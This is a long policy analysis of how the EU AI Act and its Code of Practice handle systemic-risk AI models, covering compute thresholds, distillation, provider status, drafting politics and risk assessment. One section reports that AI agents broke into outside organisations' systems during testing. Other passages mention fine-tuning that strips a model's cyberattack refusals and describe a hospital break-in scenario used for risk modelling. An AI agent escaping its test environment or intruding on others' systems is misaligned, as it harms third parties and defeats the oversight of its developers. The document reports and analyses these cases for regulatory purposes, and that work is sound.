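The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, which has 60 experts according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the kinds of input and output the model handles. After six months, the provider may ask the Commission to reconsider if it has new reasons. Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets.

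The two procedures are meant to correct opposite mistakes, but one is easier to start than the other. A provider whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission and has a strong incentive to contest a classification it thinks is wrong. A model below the threshold that matches the best available models still carries systemic risk under the Act, but under the guidelines its provider normally has no duty to notify anyone, so the Commission has to find the model itself.

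### What speaks for compute, and what it misses

Compute is a useful basis for a threshold because a company knows it before the model exists. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, points out that providers control how much compute they allocate, so they know whether they will exceed the threshold. Nobody can measure a model's hacking ability that early. A threshold based on test scores would also give developers a reason to seek low scores, whereas a regulator can check a compute estimate against chip purchases and cloud bills. Small developers can use a simple calculation to confirm that they fall below a compute threshold.

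Compute is less closely tied to danger. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* objects that an efficient model below the threshold may have more dangerous abilities than an inefficient one just above it. It also cites an Austrian regulator's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The Act therefore presumes that this ageing model is among the most advanced, though a newer and better one might fall below the threshold.

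Distillation makes the problem worse. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student picks up some of the teacher's skill with much less compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute that trained the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total. Suppose a student has 30 billion active parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, two trillion of them generated by Larkmoor's model. Training the student takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If the generated data isn't public, the compute used to produce it also counts, which adds about 1.2 × 10²⁴. The total is then 4.8 × 10²⁴, less than half the threshold, even though the teacher is well above it.

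If Larkmoor made both models, the Commission might still treat them as one. Under the guidelines, everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run counts as a single model, and distillation is listed among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw. The Commission would find it harder to apply this approach to a rival that trained its own student model on Larkmoor's outputs.

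Reinforcement learning causes a different difficulty. The model attempts many tasks, such as programming problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The guidelines count this compute in principle, although the simple formula leaves out the compute used to generate the attempts. But every operation counts equally toward the threshold, even though 10²⁴ operations spent practising break-ins could plausibly add far more hacking ability than the same number spent on another batch of web pages. A provider can also continue this training after release, so a model may cross the threshold long after its first assessment.

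The total doesn't include computation at the time of use. A user can make a rare success likely by letting a model reason for longer or make more attempts. If a model breaks into a test system in 2 percent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, with no change in training compute.

Governments have mostly argued about raising the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the classification. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update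 by April 2026, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

Whether the threshold should rise depends on what "systemic risk" means. The Act's definition is relative, and the European Commission says it doesn't refer to a fixed level of capabilities. Under that definition, the threshold should rise as the best models improve and older ones drop out of the top group. But a model that can break into a hospital's computers doesn't become harmless because a better one has appeared, though the hospital's defences may have improved in the meantime. If the concern is a fixed level of danger, more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold. The July 2026 text doesn't resolve this tension, which supports Carey's criticism of the term "systemic risk".

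Compute seems a good reason to examine a model, but a poor basis for a final decision about it. The Act reflects this reasonably well by combining a presumption with a power to designate, as long as the Commission looks for dangerous models below the compute threshold. The Commission can also supplement the threshold with capability tests, which would probably help more than changing the threshold alone.

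### Who the provider is

Larkmoor is the provider of the model it develops and markets, even if it gives the model away or uploads it to someone else's website. A provider outside the EU has the same duties as one inside it and must normally appoint a representative in the EU.

The answer is less obvious when Larkmoor supplies the model to a customer in Canada, which builds it into an app and sells the app in the EU. Under the European Commission's guidelines, Larkmoor is still the provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU. If it has, the Canadian company becomes the provider of a model it didn't train, and it could struggle to comply because it may have no way of learning what data Larkmoor used. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the exclusion might let developers offer certain models only in some regions, but that the guidelines don't explain how to word it.

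### When a modified model gets a new provider

Many companies adapt a model before selling a product based on it. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original, which for Larkmoor's second model means more than 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

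A legal software company that trains the model on ten billion tokens of contracts uses 1.8 × 10²² operations, less than 0.1% of those used to train the original. The company doesn't become a provider of a general-purpose model, though it may have duties for the product it builds.

Another company continues training the model on six trillion tokens of scientific papers and text in other languages. This takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or 40 percent of the original model's training compute. The company is now the provider of a systemic-risk model. It must notify the Commission and assess the risks, although its technical documentation can be limited to what it changed. If a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead set the cutoff for becoming a provider at a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a systemic-risk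 model.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. This protects thousands of small businesses from duties they could hardly perform. But the amount of training is a poor guide to how much the risk has changed. A short round of fine-tuning, using a tiny fraction of the original compute, might remove a model's refusals to help with cyberattacks. The Commission could still argue that this changes the systemic risk significantly, since the threshold of one-third of the original compute is only an indication. However, a company that had relied on the threshold would have reason to feel misled.

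Teichmann calls the point at which a modifier becomes a provider one of the Act's most significant grey areas. He suggests asking how far the modification alters the model's behaviour, or whether the company has repurposed the model for a high-risk use. Asking about behaviour would tie the rule more closely to the actual danger. However, a start-up can add up its compute quickly but may not know how to run the tests needed to measure a change in behaviour. A separate rule for deliberately removing safeguards might cover the worst cases without requiring every modifier to run those tests.

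### Reaching the market

A model reaches the EU market when someone first supplies it there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Offering it as a download, through a chatbot or through a software interface counts. The European Commission also counts internal use in a process that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. The law firm Paul Weiss describes the implications of including internal use as potentially wide-reaching. If Larkmoor used an unreleased model to screen European job applicants, the model would probably count as being on the market, but it probably wouldn't if Larkmoor used it only to tidy up notes from staff meetings.

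A provider that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The European Commission applies this extension to the model's whole lifecycle. Since further training by the same provider doesn't create a new model, an updated version built on an old pre-training run seems to keep the later deadline. This gives companies some reason to keep updating old models, but the advantage ends in 2027, and competition will usually push them to train new ones sooner.

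### Models that escape before release

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into outside organisations' computer systems during testing. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies and that the cases raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes its testing environment.

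*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach. The text gives this view considerable support. The definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development work on a model before that point. The Act also defines a provider as a company that has put the model on the market. On this reading, an unreleased model is outside the regulated category and has no provider.

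A Commission official takes a broader view. According to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, the official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, as an example. Arab48 reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has said more generally that the rules cover the life cycle of models.

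Some provisions do appear to apply during development. Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of systemic-risk models. The Act's preamble calls for measures throughout a model's lifecycle, which the European Commission considers to begin with the large pre-training run. A provider may also have to notify the Commission before it finishes training a model.

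These passages are good evidence that a company must answer for how it developed a model it sells, but weaker evidence that it has any duties for a model it never sells. The official's position is also hard to reconcile with the definition of reaching the market, because nobody supplies a model to the owner of the server it breaks into. Article 2(8) may help the Commission a little because it doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. But the Act uses that phrase for temporary trials of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape doesn't look much like such a trial.

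The Commission has two narrower arguments that seem stronger. The first is that if the escaped agent came from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale, the two count as one model under the guidelines, so the agent's model is already on the market. The second is that the company was also using the unreleased model for internal work that its public service depended on. Either argument could succeed without applying the Act to every experiment, but both depend on facts that vary by case.

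Even if the official is right, the law would start to apply late. The AI Office could demand a report on the incident, since the guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches among the incidents a provider must report. But if the rules don't apply during testing, the company had no enforceable duty under the Act to build a secure test environment. The possibility of regulation after an escape still gives the company some reason to be careful.

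The Code covers more of the development period. Signatories, which include both companies, promise to run lighter evaluations at chosen points in the model's lifecycle and a full risk assessment before release. But the Code doesn't extend the Act's scope, so if a court decided that a model in testing was outside the Act, the Commission couldn't fine a signatory just for breaking one of these promises.

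In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most consequential provisions on these models have more than one reasonable interpretation. This provision looks like one of them. The lawyers' argument seems stronger for a wholly new model that nobody outside the company has used, while the Commission's seems stronger for an update to a model already on sale.

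### Covering the company instead of the model

Distilled students and unreleased models are hard to cover because the Act attaches its duties to a model and its release. A legislature could instead attach them to the company, for example by requiring any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing AI to manage the risks of all that work. Larkmoor's distilled student would then be covered along with its teacher, and an agent in a test environment would be covered from the first day of testing. Spending appears in company accounts, and a new training technique wouldn't make the threshold meaningless. The approach also suits duties that concern the whole organisation, such as protecting its computers from theft.

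The main weakness of a spending threshold is that it can miss small developers. A company that spent $20 million on distilling a rival's best model could produce something dangerous and have no obligations under the law. Developers might also divide their spending among affiliates, so the law would have to count a corporate group's spending together. A regulator in Brussels would find it hard to check the accounts of a laboratory in another country. Revenue is easier to verify but less relevant, because a well-funded start-up can train a very advanced model before it has sold anything.

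The American state laws test both the model and the company, and a company owes the main duties only if both tests are met. This exempts small firms, but also well-funded start-ups. A law that applied when either test was met would cover more of the risk, particularly if the regulator could also designate a dangerous model from a small developer. The EU can already designate models, but it would probably have to amend the AI Act to add a company test, because the Commission's delegated power under Article 51 covers only the thresholds and benchmarks for classifying models.

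## Writing the detailed rules with the industry

A company that knows the AI Act covers its model still has to find out what the Act requires. Larkmoor, for example, must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, but the Act doesn't specify which ones. It leaves such details for others to write. Soder and Prović (2025) explain in *From Code to Compliance* that legislators kept the Act broad so that it would last.

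In EU product law, standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC traditionally write the detailed rules. They can take years to write a standard, but the duties on general-purpose models were due to begin only a year after the Act entered into force, so the Code served as a faster substitute.

### Thirteen experts and 1,400 participants

Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. Together with the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Office must ensure that a code covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models. The Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, stated that codes should be ready by 2 May 2025.

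Work on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice began in July 2024. According to the European Commission, the AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, and more than 1,400 participants from companies, universities, civil society, copyright holders and governments took part. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists four working groups, which dealt with transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risk, technical ways to reduce it, and its governance. Over three rounds of consultation, the experts revised the text using more than 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops.

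Companies therefore commented on rules that outsiders drafted. This gave them less control than they would have under Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, in which each company drafts its own rules. Signatories do that kind of drafting later in the EU scheme, when they write their safety frameworks.

The process ran late. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis written between the second and third drafts, the second draft appeared on 19 December 2024 and the third was due in mid-February. The chairs then took at least another month to work in comments and make the text legally robust. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, only 23 days before the duties began. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a list on a Portuguese government website, dates the Commission's guidelines to 18 July and its template for summarising training data to 24 July.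 Providers therefore had all three documents only nine days before they had to comply.

The Commission and the AI Board then confirmed that the Code was an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. As amended in 2026, Article 56 requires the Commission to assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and to publish its assessment. Coverage is a fairly modest test, because a code could address every duty and still permit weak methods. The Commission and the Board must also keep monitoring whether a code achieves its objectives. This monitoring may matter more in the long run, since companies' reports could show that a method that seemed sound in theory misses obvious dangers.

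### What the bargaining changed

Much of the argument during drafting was about whether the Code could require more than the Act. Companies said it should add nothing to the Act's explicit requirements. Civil society groups wanted stronger measures, including compulsory assessment by outsiders.

The dispute over external evaluation ended in a compromise. Many providers preferred to assess themselves, and *The AI Act's GPAI Code* reports that regulators and civil society favoured mandatory third-party audits, particularly for high-risk uses. The final Code requires external evaluation, but only in specified circumstances. Gustavo Gil Gasiola, in Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), still called the provision controversial. Its effect now depends on how often companies can argue that those circumstances don't apply.

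Soder and Prović note that earlier drafts included protections for whistleblowers, while the final text only refers to the existing EU whistleblowing directive. That directive probably wouldn't protect an employee in the United States, where many of the leading developers do most of their work. If a Larkmoor engineer in San Francisco knew that her team had run fifty attempts at a hacking task after promising five hundred, she would have to rely on American law for protection. The AI Office might then learn about the shortcut only if it asked for the right records.

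Harm to fundamental rights can count as a systemic risk under the Act, but the Code's default list of risks consists of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offences and harmful manipulation. An appendix describes the types of systemic risk more broadly, so a signatory can't ignore risks outside the default list. Still, Larkmoor must always examine its model's hacking ability, while it has more freedom to decide that discrimination isn't a systemic risk of that model.

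The shorter list is defensible because discrimination often depends on how a customer uses a model, for example to screen job applicants, and the Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of that kind. But a biased model can pass its bias to every product built on it, which closely fits the Act's description of a harm that spreads at scale. The list also favours dangers that developers already have some tests for. That makes the Code easier to apply, but ease of testing is a poor reason to treat one harm as more important than another.

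### How much influence the companies had

Critics suspected that large companies had more influence over the Code than everyone else. Counting participants can't settle this, because a small group may send a detailed submission that nobody uses. Soder and Prović acknowledge the danger of tokenism, in which organisers invite many people for appearances. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes intense lobbying and criticism of the draft rules by industry executives. According to Verfassungsblog, by July 2025 companies were also pressing the EU to pause enforcement for two years.

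Companies could refuse to sign the Code, which gave them a kind of leverage that other participants lacked. The AI Office needed the leading developers to use the Code, so the drafters had reason to worry about losing them. A digital rights group could criticise the Code but couldn't make it useless by withdrawing.

The final text is weaker evidence of undue influence than it may seem. The drafters had a legal reason to hold back, because a code can help companies carry out their duties under the Act but can't create new ones. That limit could explain the loss of the whistleblower provisions just as well as lobbying could. External evaluation also stayed in the Code despite opposition. Companies probably had considerable influence over the Code without controlling it, but this would be much easier to judge if each major deletion had come with a published explanation.

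The drafting mattered because so much of the scheme's substance is in the Code. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse, while the Code calls for extensive measures to prevent it. They also warn that provider discretion and industry involvement in setting standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents. This warning applies as much to interpreting the Code as to drafting it, because a company that lost an argument over the wording can still interpret it in its own favour when applying the Code to its own model.

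### What signing does in law

Sources disagree about the Code's legal effect. The AI Act gives a presumption of conformity only to companies that follow a harmonised standard, which experts write at the Commission's request and the EU cites in its Official Journal. The presumption means that the law treats a company as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* is therefore mistaken in claiming that signatories can use their adherence "as a presumption of conformity" once the AI Office finds a code adequate.

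Under the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers may rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. Complying with a harmonised standard grants a presumption of conformity, but only for the duties that the standard covers. Article 55 contains a parallel rule for systemic-risk models. In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amending regulation whose preamble confirms that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

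| Route | Legal effect | Available in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the Code | Helps the provider demonstrate compliance, without a presumption | Yes |
| Follow a harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity for the duties that the standard covers | No |
| Use another method | The provider must show "alternative adequate means" for the Commission to assess | Yes |

Suppose a future harmonised standard calls for two hundred attempts at each hacking task, and Larkmoor makes two hundred. The law would presume that Larkmoor had met the duty covered by the standard, and the Commission would have to show otherwise. If Larkmoor had followed the Code instead, it would have good evidence of compliance, but the Commission could decide that the evidence fell short without first overcoming a presumption.

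In practice the difference may be small for now, because the European Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. The Commission also maintains that the Code itself imposes no obligations, so a signatory that drops a commitment doesn't automatically break the Act. But it loses its simplest proof of compliance and must show in another way that it met the underlying duty. The Act also lets the Commission consider commitments under a code when it sets a fine.

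Signing does not change a company's duties under other laws. As Soder and Prović point out, a company can follow the whole copyright chapter and still lose a copyright case, because courts decide whether it has infringed anyone's rights.

### The Commission's lost power to extend the Code

Besides assessing a code, the Commission could until July 2026 approve it through an implementing act, a binding measure that sets uniform conditions for applying an EU law. Approval would give the code "general validity" throughout the EU, a phrase the Act never defined.

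*The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes two readings of the Commission's power to give the Code general validity. The narrower one follows EU data protection law, which also lets the Commission give codes general validity, but where this mainly means recognition across national borders. That would have added little to the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, because the Commission already enforces them for the whole EU. The broader reading draws on German labour law, under which the state can extend an agreement between unions and employers to every employer in a sector. On this reading, the Commission could have made the Code binding on companies that had refused to sign it. The article calls both readings defensible but favours the broader one, partly because it would stop companies gaining an advantage by staying out.

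The 2026 amendment ended the debate by removing the approval procedure and the reference to general validity from Article 56(6), so reports that the Commission lost this power are correct. According to the preamble, codes have limited legal effect and so don't strictly need approval by an implementing act. Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code, apparently a leftover from the earlier procedure, but the preamble makes clear that providers can rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate.

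The Commission seems to have kept the power to adopt binding common rules for all providers, whether or not they signed, if it finds a code inadequate. The amendment replaced only paragraph 6 of Article 56 and so appears to leave this power intact. However, the Commission can't make a successful code binding on a company that won't sign.

A developer might decline to sign the Code because it expects the AI Office to spend its limited time on companies that signed and then fell short. Officials can check a signatory's detailed promises one by one, but a non-signatory can submit a general account of its methods, which takes much longer to evaluate. The Office can reduce this advantage for non-signatories by using the Code as a benchmark for every company. Verfassungsblog anticipated that the Code could play this role even without universal adoption. A company with a better method would lose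 nothing, since it could still explain why its method is better.

### Who signed and who stayed out

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller European developers, such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. The safety chapter applies only to the few signatories with a systemic-risk model, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how much of the most advanced AI the chapter covers.

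Meta, the most prominent absentee, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is still not on the list. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on it either, but that doesn't show that they refused. The Commission notes that some signatures take time to appear.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter of the Code and skipped the chapters on transparency and copyright. Article 56 expressly allows a provider without a systemic-risk model to do the opposite, skipping the safety chapter and limiting itself to the duties in Article 53. When the Code came out, it was unclear, according to Verfassungsblog, whether the Commission would accept partial adherence. The Commission accepted xAI's signature, but xAI must show by other adequate means that it meets the duties covered by the chapters it skipped.

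That choice lets xAI avoid specific promises in the copyright chapter, such as excluding certain websites when it collects training data and setting up a complaints procedure for copyright holders. xAI still needs a copyright policy, but it can propose a different one. If the Commission accepts a noticeably weaker policy, other companies will have a reason to sign only the chapters they like.

A full signatory mainly gains predictability. The AI Office knows which document to compare with the company's conduct, and the company knows what the Office will look for. A rival that hadn't signed could run the same hacking tests as Larkmoor, but it would have to explain from scratch how they satisfy Article 55. Soder and Prović expect companies in that position to face greater scrutiny, which would make the Code the practical choice for most providers.

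Signatories also received a promise of leniency for the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026. If a company signed but didn't carry out every commitment at once, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and work with it towards full compliance. The Commission couldn't yet fine anyone, so the promise probably mattered most as reassurance that the Commission wouldn't punish signatories later for what they had failed to do that year.

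### Keeping the Code up to date

Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. A group like this can deal with practical questions that arise between formal revisions. For instance, two companies may disagree about whether a minor update to a model calls for a new assessment. Settling the question once is better than letting each company choose the answer that saves it money.

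The taskforce could also allow companies to renegotiate the Code with less public scrutiny. A series of lenient interpretations can weaken a commitment without changing its wording, and most of the people who helped draft the Code aren't in the taskforce, because it is made up of signatories. Publishing the taskforce's interpretations would let outsiders object before companies came to rely on them.

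Formal revision is slower. The European Commission has committed the AI Office to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. The Office may facilitate an earlier update if technology or the risks change, or if problems emerge in practice. It may also propose a simpler procedure for revisions. Repeating the original process each time would take about a year, and some of the new text might be out of date by then.

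Harmonised standards are supposed to take over from the code eventually. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* says they are not expected before August 2027. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems give reason to expect delays. The European Union postponed those rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly because the standards weren't ready and partly because national authorities were late too. The general-purpose duties, by contrast, began on schedule with a code in place, which is perhaps the best practical argument for having written one.

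The Act lets providers rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published", but doesn't fully explain what happens to the Code after that. The more sensible reading is that the Code remains useful for whatever the standard leaves out, since the presumption of conformity extends only as far as the standard does. The wording could also mean that the Code loses its function as soon as any relevant standard appears, but then a narrow standard on documentation could remove the agreed way of showing compliance with copyright duties without replacing it.

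Standards would also change who helps write the rules. Traditional standards bodies usually allow limited public input, and their participation fees can exclude smaller organisations, according to Soder and Prović. A weak standard would do more damage than a weak code because companies that follow a standard are presumed to comply. The EU should therefore want at least as much outside scrutiny of the standards as it had of the Code, but the usual procedure seems likely to provide less.

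### Choices for the next drafters

The EU published another code under the AI Act, on marking AI-generated content, in June 2026. Anyone drafting such a code has to decide how specific to make it. The general-purpose Code is fairly precise about procedure. It lists risks that signatories must examine and specifies when they must do so and how they must document the results. Soder and Prović find it more prescriptive than the voluntary commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. But companies can choose their own safeguards, provided these are state of the art.

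This is a reasonable division, because a reporting deadline stays useful for longer than a particular technical safeguard. The Code is less satisfactory where it lets each company set its own criteria for an acceptable risk. Two companies could both follow the Code, get the same result in a hacking test, and make opposite decisions about release. Nobody could have justified a common limit for every risk in 2025. But after a few years of model reports, the AI Office should be able to see where companies' criteria agree and turn some of them into shared minimums.

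Drafters must also decide how to treat promises that exceed the legal minimum. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* warns that companies will stop making such promises if regulators enforce them like legal duties, and suggests clearly separating the two. A signatory could then try a more demanding test without creating a new liability. But companies might spend the next negotiation trying to move inconvenient duties into the voluntary part of the code. Drafters could limit this by requiring every statutory duty to have at least one matching commitment outside that part.

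Who takes part in writing the rules affects both their content and whether people trust them. Soder and Prović cite surveys in which 82 percent of American voters said that technology executives can't regulate themselves, while 63 percent thought government regulators lacked an adequate understanding of new technology. Independent chairs are a plausible answer to both complaints, though polls can't show that they write better rules. Chairs still need technical information from companies, and excluding the people who run the tests would be foolish. It would help to give civil society groups enough money and time to answer the companies' technical claims, because a group that can't afford an expert gains little from an invitation to comment.

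*The AI Act's GPAI Code* proposed separate codes for intellectual property, transparency and risk reduction. Each group could then negotiate only the issues it cared about, and drafters could revise one code without reopening the others. The final Code partly followed this approach, with three separately authored chapters. Separate chapters also make it easier for a company to sign only some of them, as xAI did. To discourage this, drafters could keep the chapters separate but offer the benefits of signing only to companies that accept every chapter relevant to their models.

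Revising a voluntary code is harder than revising a statute in one respect, because a company that signed the 2025 Code could refuse a stricter version, while a legislature can tighten a law without asking companies to join again. Frequent small updates to the technical details would give companies fewer occasions to reconsider their signatures than a complete rewrite every two years, particularly if the original text explained how the updates would work.

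## Assessing and reducing systemic risk inside the company

Article 55 of the AI Act gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four main duties. It must evaluate the model, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from intruders.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into ten commitments for signatories. The company first writes its safety framework. For each model, it then identifies the risks, works out how each could lead to harm, tests the model, estimates the risk and compares the result with limits it set in advance. The company may proceed if the risk is acceptable; otherwise, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps. It explains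 its reasoning to the AI Office in a model report.

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has drafted a framework for an imaginary developer. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code and also on California's SB 53, so it gives a good idea of what the commitments look like in detail. METR doesn't recommend the draft or claim that it would make the risks acceptable, and it left some of the hardest passages blank.

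### When the company has to look

A signatory must have its framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It must also complete a full assessment before release. During development it runs lighter tests, which can be automated, at points that it chooses and justifies. METR's imaginary developer runs them whenever the effective computing power behind the model doubles, after each later stage of training, and before it gives the model new tools or lets more teams use it. If a test result is worrying, the company must investigate further.

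After release, the company must repeat the full assessment if it plans a change that would seriously undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable, and it must do so before customers get the new version. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. At least once a year, the company reviews the framework and any failures to follow it.

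A company can skip some of this work, such as external evaluation, by showing that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), apart from minor differences, and must not create a materially different way for harm to occur. This saves effort on minor models, but the older model need not have gone through a full assessment itself. It can be any model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The company may therefore overlook the same risks in the new model that it overlooked in the old one.

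### Four risks that every signatory examines

A signatory must always examine four risks. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk covers models that make attacks or accidents involving such materials much easier or much more harmful. Cyber offence covers large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, such as those that run a power grid. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation means using a model to distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do, for example through deception or personal targeting.

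To find other risks, the company starts from five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It lists what might go wrong under each, using past incidents, information about similar models and any warnings from the AI Office. It then considers possible causes. The Code lists fourteen capabilities, such as operating autonomously, and ten propensities (tendencies such as discriminatory bias). It also lists circumstances that could make harm more likely, such as the number of users and the tools the model can use. The company then decides which of these risks are systemic.

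Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the Act defines systemic risk too narrowly by tying it to the abilities of the most advanced models, since finance researchers look for it in how institutions interact. They describe four levels at which AI could cause a systemic failure: a single widely used model, several models that fail in the same way, a model built into a large online platform, and a model built into an institution such as a police force.

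The Code addresses part of this criticism by requiring signatories to consider bias, false statements and interactions with other AI systems as possible sources of systemic risk. But it keeps the Act's requirement that the risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities, which its drafters had no power to remove. Suppose Larkmoor finds that both its new model and its five-year-old model reject qualified job applicants from one ethnic group. The harm could be very large, but Larkmoor could still argue that it isn't systemic under the Act because it doesn't depend on any new capability. Hacker and colleagues seem right that this is a poor reason to exclude the harm.

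### From a scenario to a measurement

For each risk, the company describes at least one scenario in which harm occurs. METR's examples include a self-spreading program that uses newly discovered software flaws to damage critical systems, and a person with basic biology training who develops a dangerous pathogen with the model's help. Larkmoor might describe a small criminal group that uses its model to break into a hospital's network and lock the patient records.

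Risk modelling breaks the scenario into steps, which helps Larkmoor decide what to test. The group has to find a way in, gain an administrator's privileges, move to the machines that hold the records and disable the backups. If criminals can already buy access to hospital networks cheaply, a model that helps with the first step adds little risk, and the later steps deserve more attention. Larkmoor also gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as records of past attacks, the abilities of rival models and the opinions of hospital security staff.

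The company then tests the model. Under the Code, the tests must meet the standards of a good experiment. The results should be accurate in the test setting, which requires enough attempts and no test answers in the training data. They should also be a reasonable guide to what happens outside that setting, and other researchers should be able to reproduce them. The company must also include open-ended testing, because a fixed list of tasks can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to list.

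The testers must also try hard to draw out the model's best performance, a practice specialists call elicitation. They must at least match what the attackers in the scenario could manage, for example by giving the model hacking tools, more computing time or extra training. As appropriate, they get a version with the fewest safeguards, since testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got past it. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for testing for most risks and methods, so a company that allowed two would have trouble defending its result.

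As written, these requirements rule out the outdated hacking tasks described earlier. Predicting what happens outside the laboratory is harder. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending business. A later version did much better in the company's own offices, but when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. In this case the model was less competent outside the company than inside it. The opposite would be more worrying, because a model that fails to break into a laboratory's practice network might succeed against a hospital's badly maintained one.

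Finally, the company estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It may express this as a probability distribution, as a range of damage in euros, or in words such as "moderate" or "critical". METR gives the damage in several of its scenarios as "$X billion" and leaves the developer to fill in the X. Allowing words is sensible when nobody has the data for a number, but then nobody may be able to show that a company was wrong to call a risk moderate.

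### How well public tests cover the list

A company that wants to save time will look first for existing tests. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked how many questions in well-known public benchmarks concern the capabilities and propensities listed in the Code. They reviewed five large developers' documentation, chose five benchmarks that those companies used, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions.

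There were too many questions to classify by hand, so the researchers used an AI model. Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions. The researchers tested three models on that sample and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed most closely with the experts, to classify the whole collection. Its agreement score was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

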